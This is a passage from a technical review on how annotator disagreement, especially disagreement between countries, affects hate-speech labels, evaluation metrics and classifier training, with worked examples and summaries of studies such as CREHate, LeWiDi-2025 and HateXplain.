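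Recruiting more people doesn't help if they all label different posts. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos analysed a toxicity dataset with 17,280 annotators but only five per comment. They tried every way of grouping each comment's annotators, and on many comments no grouping could fully explain their disagreement.

A compromise called partial pooling combines a country's own votes with the overall rate. If k of a country's n annotators vote "hate" and the overall rate is q, the estimate is

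(k + mq)/(n + m).

The number m, called the prior weight, determines how strongly the overall rate pulls on the country's result. It works like adding m imaginary votes that split in the same proportions as everyone else's. If all three annotators from a country vote "hate", the overall rate is 0.4 and m is 4, the estimate is (3 + 1.6)/7, or about 0.66. The raw soft label would be 1.0. (The adjustment (k + 1)/(n + 2) from the first section is the same formula with q = 0.5 and m = 2.)

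| "Hate" votes in the country | Raw soft label | Estimate with m = 4 | Estimate with m = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 25 of 25 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The right prior weight depends on how much the countries' true shares differ. In the usual statistical model behind this formula, the standard deviation of those shares is √(q(1 − q)/(m + 1)). With an overall rate q of 0.4, a prior weight m of 4 is appropriate if that standard deviation is about 0.22, and a prior weight of 23 if it is 0.10.

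Researchers can estimate m from many posts, but that value may work better for ordinary posts than for those where nationality matters most. Countries differ little on average, so the estimated m will probably be large. If a post contains a slur that people in only one country recognise, all five annotators from that country might vote "hate", but with m = 23 the estimate for their country would be only 0.51.

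Partial pooling can also reverse a country's majority label. On the 3-3-3-0-0 post, where the overall rate is 0.36, a prior weight of 4 lowers the estimate for countries A, B and C from 0.6 to 0.49, which removes their "hate" majorities. The pooled estimates may be better guesses at national opinion, but they don't record how the annotators voted, so a dataset that includes them should also include the raw votes.

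*NUTMEG* can estimate a label for a group that cast no votes on a post. It finds other posts on which the remaining groups had the same estimated labels, and averages the missing group's estimates on those posts. The researchers didn't use this feature in their experiment with real annotations because they were concerned that it might add errors.

### Models with several sources of disagreement

Multilevel models apply partial pooling to several sources of variation at once. Homan and colleagues used them to analyse more than 100,000 safety ratings of chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. In simplified form, their model is

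rating = overall level + rater + conversation + demographic groups + error.

The "rater" term is higher for people who call many conversations unsafe, and the "conversation" term is higher for conversations that many people call unsafe. The model pulls both terms towards the average, most strongly where there are few ratings. It also gives a range of plausible values for every estimate, which is especially helpful for small groups such as the ten Indigenous raters.

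Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call it unsafe. Weighting by country alone could therefore give a misleading result if, for example, most annotators from one country are women and women there judge differently from men.

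Giving each post a separate label for each country requires an additional term that lets the difference between countries vary from post to post. Without it, the model can estimate whether Indian annotators are stricter than American annotators in general, but not whether they disagree about a particular post. Homan and colleagues describe a term of this kind for ethnicity, but none of the models they report includes it or any term for country.

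### Treating people from one country as alike

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) explains how it applies to labels. White annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

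Nationality can also be a poor guide to how an individual will vote. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would call a post hate. Guesses based on the majority view in each person's country would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guesses made without knowing anyone's country.

The objection is strongest against majority labels for countries, because they leave out everyone who disagreed. A country soft label of 0.6 at least shows that 40% of the panel disagreed, but it still shouldn't be read as the view of a typical person from that country, because each annotator votes either 0 or 1.

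People from the same country or region often disagree. Krippendorff's alpha within countries was between 0.39 and 0.47 for the memes that Bui and colleagues studied. In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the others. The ratio of within-region to between-region agreement was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, and lowest in the Sinosphere, at 1.00, which means that annotators there agreed with each other no more than with annotators from other regions.

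Grouping people by their values didn't clearly work better than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six groups with similar answers to the moral questionnaire. The ratio was 1.46 in one group, higher than in any region, but 0.75 in another, whose members agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding information about annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation improves predictions of their individual labels. Their classifier learned from the past labels of 5,002 American annotators, with a separate part for each person. Adding the information made no significant difference, and neither did assigning annotators to groups at random. For women's labels, for instance, the macro-F1 score was about 62 whether the classifier used gender, random groups or neither.

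Fleisig and colleagues used ratings from the same source and did find that demographic information helped predict an individual's rating. It reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.79 points, and adding the survey answers reduced it to 0.69. Some of the second improvement may come from recognising individual annotators, because more than 90% of the combinations of answers belonged to only one annotator.

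The two results are compatible. Orlikowski and colleagues already had each annotator's own labels, so adding the annotator's group helped little, whereas Fleisig and colleagues compared their system with one that had no information about the annotators. Neither experiment tested nationality, because all the annotators were American. But Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can be a useful starting point for predicting individual decisions, and a country's average could serve the same purpose for someone whose own votes are unavailable.

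## How to test whether a label or classifier represents the annotators

Researchers usually test a hate-speech classifier by its accuracy, the share of posts on which its output matches the majority label. Accuracy can't show whether majority labels or soft labels represent the annotators better, because the majority label is by definition the single label that matches the most votes. If 60% of a panel call a post hate, a classifier that outputs "not hate" is marked wrong, even though 40% of the panel agree with it.

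Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, because researchers usually count any predicted probability of "hate" above 0.5 as "hate". Outputs of 0.61 and 0.99 get the same score on this post, although only 0.61 is close to the share of annotators who voted "hate".

A model can also be highly accurate when it is unclear how much hate a dataset contains. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compares eight AI models on social media comments from Singapore. The best model was 95% accurate against human labels, but agreement across the models had a kappa of only about 0.42. The researchers concluded that the models could not give a well-defined figure for the total amount of hate. Some of the disagreement may be due to mistakes by the weaker models.

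### Scores for one post

Soft metrics compare a classifier's probabilities with the shares of the panel that chose each verdict. If q is the share of "hate" votes and p is the predicted probability of "hate", the main ones are:

- **Cross-entropy:** −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). It is high when the classifier gives a low probability to a verdict that many people chose.
- **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:** the cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction.
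- **Manhattan distance:** the gap for "hate" plus the gap for "not hate", or 2|q − p|.
- **Squared error:** (q − p)², the basis of the Brier score.

Suppose 60% of the panel vote "hate" and the classifier outputs 0.9. The cross-entropy is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98. A prediction of 0.6, matching the panel, would get 0.67, so the KL divergence is 0.31. The Manhattan distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

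| Predicted probability of "hate" | Matches majority label | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Manhattan distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | yes | 1.85 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The prediction of 0.45 is the only one that fails on accuracy, but it is much closer to the vote than 0.90 or 0.99.

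Graded ratings need a measure that accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates a post 4 out of 5, predictions of 5 and 1 have the same Manhattan distance, although 5 is closer. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of scale points by which the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For example, the section on soft labels describes two posts with ten ratings each, both averaging 2.7. If a classifier predicts post A's mild ratings for post B, which divided people sharply, the predicted shares of ratings at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, while the real shares are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The gaps add up to a Wasserstein distance of 1.2 points, whereas comparing the averages would show no error.

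Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, and it only makes sense for a group of posts. Suppose 60% of the panel vote "hate" on each of 100 posts, which makes all 100 majority labels "hate". A classifier that gives every post a 0.6 probability of being hate is right every time with 60% confidence, so its calibration error against the majority labels is 0.4. A classifier that gives every post 0.99 has an error of only 0.01, although 0.99 is much further from the share of the panel who voted "hate".

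Kohli found the same reversal in the experiment with 100 judgments per sentence pair. The calibration error against majority labels was 0.036 for classifiers trained on majority labels and 0.098 for those trained on soft labels. The error against the shares of people who chose each answer was 0.090 for the majority-label classifiers and 0.031 for the soft-label ones.

Calibration against vote shares doesn't by itself show that a classifier represents the annotators. If 90% of annotators vote "hate" on half of the posts and 10% do on the other half, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the two halves.

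### How the choice of metric favours some classifiers

LeWiDi ("Learning With Disagreements") is a series of competitions for systems that predict how annotators differ. The first two editions scored systems with cross-entropy. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, who organised the third, dropped this metric, citing a 2024 study by Rizzi and colleagues that found it had several counterintuitive properties (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Rizzi and colleagues considered Manhattan and Euclidean distances more suitable for tasks with two possible labels, but found that the metrics they examined had limitations for tasks with more than two.

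In the table, a perfect prediction for a contested post has a cross-entropy of 0.67. An imperfect prediction of 0.9 for a post that everyone calls hate has a cross-entropy of 0.11, which looks much better because lower scores are better. A dataset with more contested posts therefore gives every classifier a worse score. KL divergence corrects this, but both measures become infinite if a classifier gives zero probability to a verdict that even one person chose. A single overconfident prediction can therefore outweigh hundreds of good ones, whereas Manhattan distance never exceeds 2.

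Manhattan distance can favor the wrong classifier when panels are small. If 10% of a population would call a post hate, a random panel of five often has no "hate" votes, and a classifier that outputs 0 matches that panel exactly. Averaged over random panels, that classifier's Manhattan distance is 0.20, while a classifier that outputs the true share, 0.1, does worse at 0.24. Squared error and cross-entropy avoid this problem because the true share gets the best average score on both.

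The way classifiers are trained can also make the comparison favour soft labels. Classifiers that learn from soft labels are often trained to minimise KL divergence, and Kohli points out that scoring them on KL divergence reuses their training objective. Classifiers trained on majority labels were trained to predict a different target, although the test isn't circular, because the test items are new. Kohli therefore also reports squared error and entropy correlation, which none of the classifiers were trained on. If a comparison uses only accuracy or only KL divergence, the choice of metric can largely decide the result.

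### New annotators and small panels

Researchers can test whether a classifier has learned something about people in general or about one panel's habits by holding out annotators. They score the classifier only against people whose labels it never trained on. Testing only on new posts doesn't show which it has learned.

Kohli trained classifiers on labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and scored them against the other 20. The classifiers trained on soft labels still did best, with an entropy correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for majority labels. Their KL divergence rose from 0.136 in the main experiment to 0.171. By a standard approximation, the extra noise from scoring against 20 votes instead of 100 adds about 0.04, which is enough to explain the whole increase, so the rise doesn't show that the classifiers did worse on new people.

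The same noise limits how well any classifier can score. If 40% of a population would call a post hate, a classifier that outputs exactly 0.4 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the soft label of a random panel of five. The distance falls to 0.15 for 25 people and 0.08 for 100. With squared error, researchers can estimate the part of the error due to sampling as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the panel's soft label and n its size, and subtract it from the total.

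Disagreement between panels also limits a classifier's accuracy. In CREHate, two random panels of five annotators had the same majority on about 81% of posts. Suppose a classifier always predicted the verdict that most of the population favoured, and this matched a panel's majority with probability m. Two panels would then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is the same for every post, 81% agreement means that m is about 89%. If the population is evenly split on 38% of posts and all panels reach the same majority on the rest, m averages 81%. This ideal classifier would therefore score between 81% and 89%, so a score of 85% could be close to the highest achievable.

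Held-out annotators share the biases of the pool they come from. If the whole pool comes from one country, testing on held-out annotators can't show how well the classifier represents people in other countries.

### Errors that a pooled score hides

For the 5-5-0-0-0 post from the previous section, a prediction of 0.4 matches the pooled soft label exactly, so it gets the best possible score on every pooled metric. But it is too low by 0.6 for two countries and too high by 0.4 for the other three, an average absolute error of 0.48. The table shows the results when a classifier predicts the pooled label exactly.

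| "Hate" votes by country | Prediction | Pooled error | Average error across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2-2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-3-3-0-0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 5-5-0-0-0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.48 |

Squared errors show exactly what the pooled score leaves out. If x is the prediction, p the pooled share and p_c the share in country c, then with equal panels

mean of (p_c − x)² = (p − x)² + mean of (p_c − p)².

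The pooled score contains only the first term on the right. The second term is the disagreement between countries, which is 0.24 for the 5-5-0-0-0 post. No amount of training lets a classifier with one output per post reduce this term, because that requires a separate output for each country.

Researchers should also record whether each prediction is too high or too low. If a classifier's predictions for Singapore are too high on most posts, the classifier is stricter than the Singaporean annotators. If they are too high on some posts and too low on others, it may be wrong about particular slurs or topics, which adjusting its overall strictness wouldn't fix.

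Some of the error measured for each country is always due to chance. If 40% of people in every country would call a post hate, a prediction of 0.4 would still differ by 0.17 on average from the share of a five-person panel that calls it hate.

Held-out votes can test the labels themselves, without a classifier. Remove one person's vote, calculate a soft label from the remaining votes, and measure the squared error between that label and the missing vote, counting "hate" as 1 and "not hate" as 0. Repeating this for all 25 people gives the following averages:

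| "Hate" votes by country | Country label (4 compatriots) | Pooled label (24 others) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2-2 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 3-3-3-0-0 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5-5-0-0-0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The country label does worse on the first post because it depends on only four people and nationality makes no difference there. It does much better on the last post. Averaging over a whole dataset would show whether knowing the country makes up for the smaller panel. In CREHate, the pooled label might well do better overall, since countries differ only slightly more than random panels do, but still do worse on the posts that divide countries. The same test could help choose the prior weight for partial pooling.

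### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Testing predictions for each annotator can also show what a pooled score hides. The two tasks in LeWiDi-2025 were to predict the soft label for each item and to predict how each annotator labeled it. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike the 2023 edition, LeWiDi-2025 did not cover hate speech.

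The most relevant dataset is MultiPICo, in which annotators decided whether replies on Reddit and Twitter were ironic. It has 18,778 post-reply pairs in nine languages, about five labels per pair, and 506 annotators whose nationality is recorded.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks. The system gives a language model examples of one annotator's earlier labels, along with demographic information, and has it predict that person's next label. It then averages the predictions for everyone who judged an item to produce the soft label.

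| MultiPICo result | Winning system | Most common answer every time | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, Manhattan distance | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Individual labels, error rate | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |

A distance of 0.422 means that the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline. Some of that error arises because each panel had only about five annotators. The improvement on individual labels is small, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that no other team did significantly better than the baseline on that task.

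The soft-label score also can't show whether a system has learned how annotators differ. PromotionGo tied with the winner on MultiPICo, scoring 0.428 without using explicit information about annotators. Its developers trained it directly on the competition's metric. Sorensen and Choi averaged predictions for the people who had judged each item, so their score measures how well the system reproduces a known panel, not how well it would predict opinion in a country.

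An annotator's past labels helped the model more than their demographic details did. The error rate on MultiPICo rose from 28.9% to 29.5% when Sorensen and Choi removed the demographic information, and to 30.5% when they gave the model only one earlier label instead of about 16. Another team, using a smaller model, found demographic information useful, especially nationality and ethnicity, so nationality may matter more when a system can't learn as much from past labels.

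The runners-up report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) that language models often predicted unanimous agreement on items that seemed simple but divided annotators. In one example, someone recalled when a few small coins could last a day and the rupee was made of silver, and someone else replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found this ironic.

All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. The main rankings also combine all nationalities, so a system's overall score wouldn't show whether it was much worse at predicting Indian annotators than Irish ones.

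### Language models and country labels

Two earlier studies scored models separately for each country, although they used majority labels. Lee and colleagues asked language models whether each CREHate post was hate, without training them for the task. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The table also includes Flan-T5, an older model from the same study, and a 2026 re-test of the dataset with a model called CALM.

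| Model | UK | US | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 68.6% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.7% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| CALM | 85.0% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-4 matches the countries' labels 78.2% of the time on average, with a gap of six percentage points between countries. Flan-T5's scores are almost equal across countries, but it matches Singapore's labels less often than GPT-4 does, so a small gap alone doesn't make a model a better choice. Researchers should report each country's score as well as the gap.

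Labels from a more divided country are harder to match, which could explain part of the gap between countries in GPT-4's accuracy. Lee and colleagues checked this by keeping only posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore, so unstable majorities probably aren't the whole explanation. The check isn't perfect, because five people from a divided population can agree by chance.

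Another country's annotators are a useful comparison for a classifier. Country pairs in CREHate agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, and GPT-4 matched a typical country's labels about as often. Adding a country's name to the question changed 6.5 to 8% of GPT-4's answers but didn't improve the match. With "in Singapore", it matched slightly fewer Singaporean labels than before (73.3%).

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained their model, CALM, to recognise cultural cues such as idioms and indirectness. It scored higher than GPT-4 for every country, and its gap between the United States and Singapore was 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4. The two models aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4's scores come from Lee and colleagues, who tested it without any training for the task. CALM's scores are within or close to the 81–89% range that an ideal classifier might reach, so its remaining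 gap may partly reflect less stable Singaporean labels.

Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested five models that process both images and text, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on Multi3Hate's translated memes. They tested each model in five languages, with and without the caption typed out. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model matched American labels best. With English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of American labels, 72.2% of German, 69.2% of Mexican, 68.7% of Chinese and 63.1% of Indian ones. Even American annotators matched the Indian labels more often than GPT-4o did, at 67%.

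Asking the question in a country's main language did not significantly change how well the models matched that country's labels. Naming the country usually lowered the match slightly.

These results could reflect American norms in the models' training, or just the share of memes the models label as hate. Of the Chinese labels, 63% are "hate". A model that labels only 51% of the memes as hate, as the American majority did, can match at most 88% of the Chinese labels, even if it ranks the memes exactly as Chinese annotators would. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Counting missed hate and false alarms for each country would help distinguish them, as would giving each country its own cut-off.

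These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, and tests of newer models that use different material for each culture don't directly update the scores. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on memes from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish sources. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest, did much better on some languages than on others. Translating captions generally made detection worse. Native-language questions and an example for each label tended to help, but the effect of native-language questions varied, and GPT-4o mini did worse with them when it had no examples.

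But each language had its own memes, annotators and labeling scheme, and the share labeled hateful ranged from 13% for Arabic to 58% for German. Uneven scores across languages could come from any of these differences. To show whether newer models still match Americans best, researchers would need to test them on posts that people in every country have judged. They would then need to compare the model's score for each country with how often a second panel from that country gives the same label as the first.

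## What classifiers learn from each kind of label

During training, a program compares the classifier's output for a post with the post's label and adjusts the classifier slightly to bring the two closer. When the possible verdicts are "hate" and "not hate", the classifier computes a score z, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability of "hate", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The program measures the mismatch between p and the label with a loss, usually the cross-entropy from the previous section, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where q is the soft label. For a majority label, y replaces q and is 1 for "hate" or 0 for "not hate".

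Training on the majority label differs from training on the soft label only in the target, which is y for the majority label and q for the soft label. The gradient, or the rate at which the loss changes with z, is p minus the target. Training moves z in the direction opposite to the gradient, so p rises if it is below the target and falls if it is above.

Suppose three of five annotators vote "hate" and the classifier outputs 0.8. Training on the majority label, which is 1, raises the output (the gradient is −0.2), while training on the soft label, which is 0.6, lowers it (the gradient is +0.2).

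### Why majority labels raise a classifier's confidence

A classifier trained repeatedly on this one post would output a score near 1 with the majority label and near 0.6 with the soft label. Real classifiers train on thousands of posts and score similar posts alike, so their scores for a group of such posts settle near the group's average label.

Suppose 60% of a population would call each post in such a group hate speech, and a random panel from that population judges each post. The average soft label is 0.6 for any panel size. The average majority label is the probability that most of a panel votes "hate", which is 0.68 for panels of five and 0.85 for panels of 25.

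| Share that would vote "hate" | Soft-label target | Majority target, panels of 3 | Panels of 5 | Panels of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A classifier trained on majority labels learns to estimate the probability that most of a panel will label a post "hate", which is the probability given by Condorcet's theorem. It can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still give 0.85 for a post that 40% of people consider harmless, because 0.85 is the probability that most of a panel of 25 will say "hate".

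The majority target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the share. If both classifiers learned their targets exactly, they would label every post the same way and be equally accurate. With small panels, one could also convert the majority classifier's output back to the share, for example from 0.68 to 0.6. With panels of 25, this is impractical because shares of 0.8 and 0.9 both give targets above 0.99.

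The labels also differ in how much they vary with the choice of annotators. For a post that 60% of annotators would call hate, a soft label from five annotators has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.47 for a majority label, so a classifier should need fewer examples to learn the soft target. For a post that 90% would call hate, the majority label varies less (0.09, compared with 0.13), so soft labels should help most where opinion is divided.

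### Targets for panels from several countries

Pooling votes from several countries increases the difference between majority-vote and soft labels. The table assumes that five random people from each of five countries judge every post.

| Share that would vote "hate", by country | Pooled soft target | Pooled majority target | Soft target per country | Majority target per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
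| 0.4 in all five | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.4 in all five | 0.32 in all five |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The posts in the top and bottom rows have the same pooled share, but a classifier trained on pooled majority labels would be much more confident that the bottom one is not hate. Every country is unanimous about the bottom post, so each panel has exactly ten "hate" votes out of 25 and the majority label is always "not hate". People within each country disagree about the top post, so some panels reach 13 "hate" votes by chance. The classifier would therefore be most confident in the "not hate" label for a post that everyone in two countries calls hate.

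Pooled soft labels avoid that false confidence, but they give the classifier the same target for both posts. To tell the posts apart, the classifier needs a separate output for each country. Even then, majority labels can teach it that two countries differ far more than they do. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would call a post hate, the soft targets differ by 20 percentage points on average. The majority targets differ by an average of 37 points with five annotators per country and 69 points with 25.

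### Training on every vote

A third option is to keep the individual votes and train on them one at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this has the same expected target as training on soft labels. With two verdicts the argument takes one line. A "hate" vote gives the gradient p − 1 and a "not hate" vote gives p, so if a share q of the votes are "hate", the average is

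q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q,

which is the soft-label gradient. The individual steps vary more, with a variance of q(1 − q), so the extra randomness is greatest for the most contested posts.

The equivalence holds for each post. If some posts have 20 votes and others have three, treating every vote as a separate example gives the posts with 20 votes more influence on the classifier. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh avoid this by using one vote per item in each pass through the data, either drawn at random or taken in rotation.

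They tested the idea on 10,000 photographs of objects and animals, with about 50 votes each.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy against the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.728 | 0.29 |
| Soft label | 86.9% | 0.510 | 0.39 |
| One random vote per pass | 87.0% | 0.505 | 0.39 |

Classifiers trained on soft labels and on random votes performed nearly identically, and both predicted the votes much better than classifiers trained on majority labels. When the researchers reduced the panels to five votes per image, random votes did slightly better than soft labels (cross-entropy 0.560 versus 0.586). The advantage was largest for images where the five votes poorly represented the full panel, perhaps because changing the label on every pass stops the classifier from fitting the peculiarities of a small panel. This would be useful for hate speech,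 where panels of three to five are normal. But the comparison used five repetitions, and no single difference remains significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

The randomly drawn labels need to keep changing during training. Holding each one fixed for 50 passes raised the cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.669.

### Majority and soft labels on other tasks

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares majority-vote and soft labels on three tasks. An existing AI model turns each text or image into a list of numbers, and only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input is trained. Each result is the average of ten runs.

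| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy hardly changed on two of the tasks, as the calculation above suggests, and rose significantly only for the sentence pairs. KL divergence fell on all three. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions it lists for the three tasks are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The smaller figure is still a clear improvement, although KL divergence favours classifiers trained on soft labels, for the reason Kohli gives.

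Classifiers trained on majority labels also overfit sooner. Their held-out loss began to rise while the soft-label classifiers were still improving. Training on a soft label of 0.6 stops raising the output once it reaches 0.6, whereas training on a majority label of 1 keeps raising it towards 1 for as long as training lasts.

Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to soft labels may come from having better labels. If a dataset has one old label per item and someone collects six new votes for each, the new soft labels correct old mistakes as well as recording disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects by training classifiers on the original labels, on the majority of the new votes, and on soft labels from the same votes. They used handwritten digits and digits that an AI model had generated and labeled. The results below are for the most capable of their three classifiers.

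| Items | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Handwritten, disputed | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Artificial, unanimous | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Artificial, disputed | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

For the artificial digits that people agreed on, most of the gain came from replacing bad labels. For the disputed handwritten digits, relabeling made no difference and soft labels added about three points. Soft labels had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities for these disputed digits, where KL divergence fell from 1.66 with the new majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. For unanimous digits, it stayed at about 0.18.

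So a fair test has to compute majority-vote and soft labels from the same votes, and it should report results on disputed items separately. One hate-speech experiment does both.

### The HateXplain experiment

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on HateXplain, where three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. All three start from BERT, a language model from 2018. The first was trained on majority labels. The second was trained on soft labels by minimising KL divergence, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy. The third, a per-annotator model, has a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who labeled at least 50 training posts, and averages the 106 predictions to classify a post.

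| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts disputed only between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
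| Average confidence when wrong, posts disputed only between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Classifiers trained on majority labels and those trained on soft labels differ only slightly in accuracy on disputed posts, and none of the differences is significant. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can restore what majority voting removed, and that dataset makers should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm.

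The gap of 22 points between unanimous and disputed posts is not strong support for that conclusion, because even an ideal classifier would have a similar gap. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, 70% of people favour one of them, and the classifier always chooses it. Three random annotators all agree with the classifier 34.3% of the time and all disagree with it 2.7% of the time, so it is right on 93% of unanimous posts. They split two to one in the classifier's favour 44.1% of the time and against it 18.9% of the time, so it is right on 70% of disputed posts, a gap of 23 points without any failure of training.

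This comparison is only rough, because HateXplain has three labels and its posts divide people to different degrees. But the accuracy on disputed posts reflects how unreliable a two-to-one majority is as much as how well the classifiers perform. The researchers report no score comparing the soft-label classifier's probabilities with the vote shares, which they would need to find out whether it represents annotators better.

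The researchers report that the per-annotator model was less confident in its mistakes than the majority-label classifier, as the sharpening calculation predicts. If 65% of annotators would choose a label, the majority in a panel of three will choose it about 72% of the time, which is close to the majority-label classifier's confidence of 0.71. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes only two possible verdicts. The per-annotator model's confidence of 0.50 is harder to interpret. It could reflect appropriate doubt, or it could result from averaging 106 outputs, many of which had little data to learn from. The researchers call the lower confidence better calibration, but showing that would also require the models' confidence when they were right.

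The highlighted words described earlier suggest why the disputed posts are hard, since some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. If two people can read the same words as evidence for different labels, a classifier can't predict from the text alone which label three other annotators will favour.

The study also can't distinguish disagreement between countries from disagreement within one country, because HateXplain doesn't record annotators' nationality. The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892 posts, but its counts for the three categories add up to 1,924. The overall accuracies fit the larger number, so the smaller one is probably a mistake and changes little.

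An earlier experiment with a larger model and more data supports the same conclusion. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) combined HateXplain with another hate-speech dataset and trained classifiers on 41,832 posts. Soft labels gave about the same macro-F1 as majority labels and slightly better calibration. Both classifiers were still highly confident on many disputed posts, which the researchers attribute to having at most five votes per post.

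People seem to prefer the output of classifiers trained on soft labels. In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) showed 36 people the probabilities that two versions of BERT, one trained on soft labels, gave for ten tweets. Participants generally found the soft-label version's probabilities a more reasonable description of the tweet. Ten tweets is a small sample, but this is one of the few tests that don't depend on the original annotators' votes.

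### Predicting each annotator separately

The per-annotator model in the HateXplain experiment follows a design from *Dealing with Disagreements*, which had much better results with it. That study used 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, and compared a majority-label classifier with three ways of predicting annotators individually:

- An ensemble trains a complete classifier for each annotator.
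- A multi-label model has one shared network that outputs a list of verdicts, one per annotator.
- A multi-task model also shares most of the network, but has a small layer of its own for each annotator.

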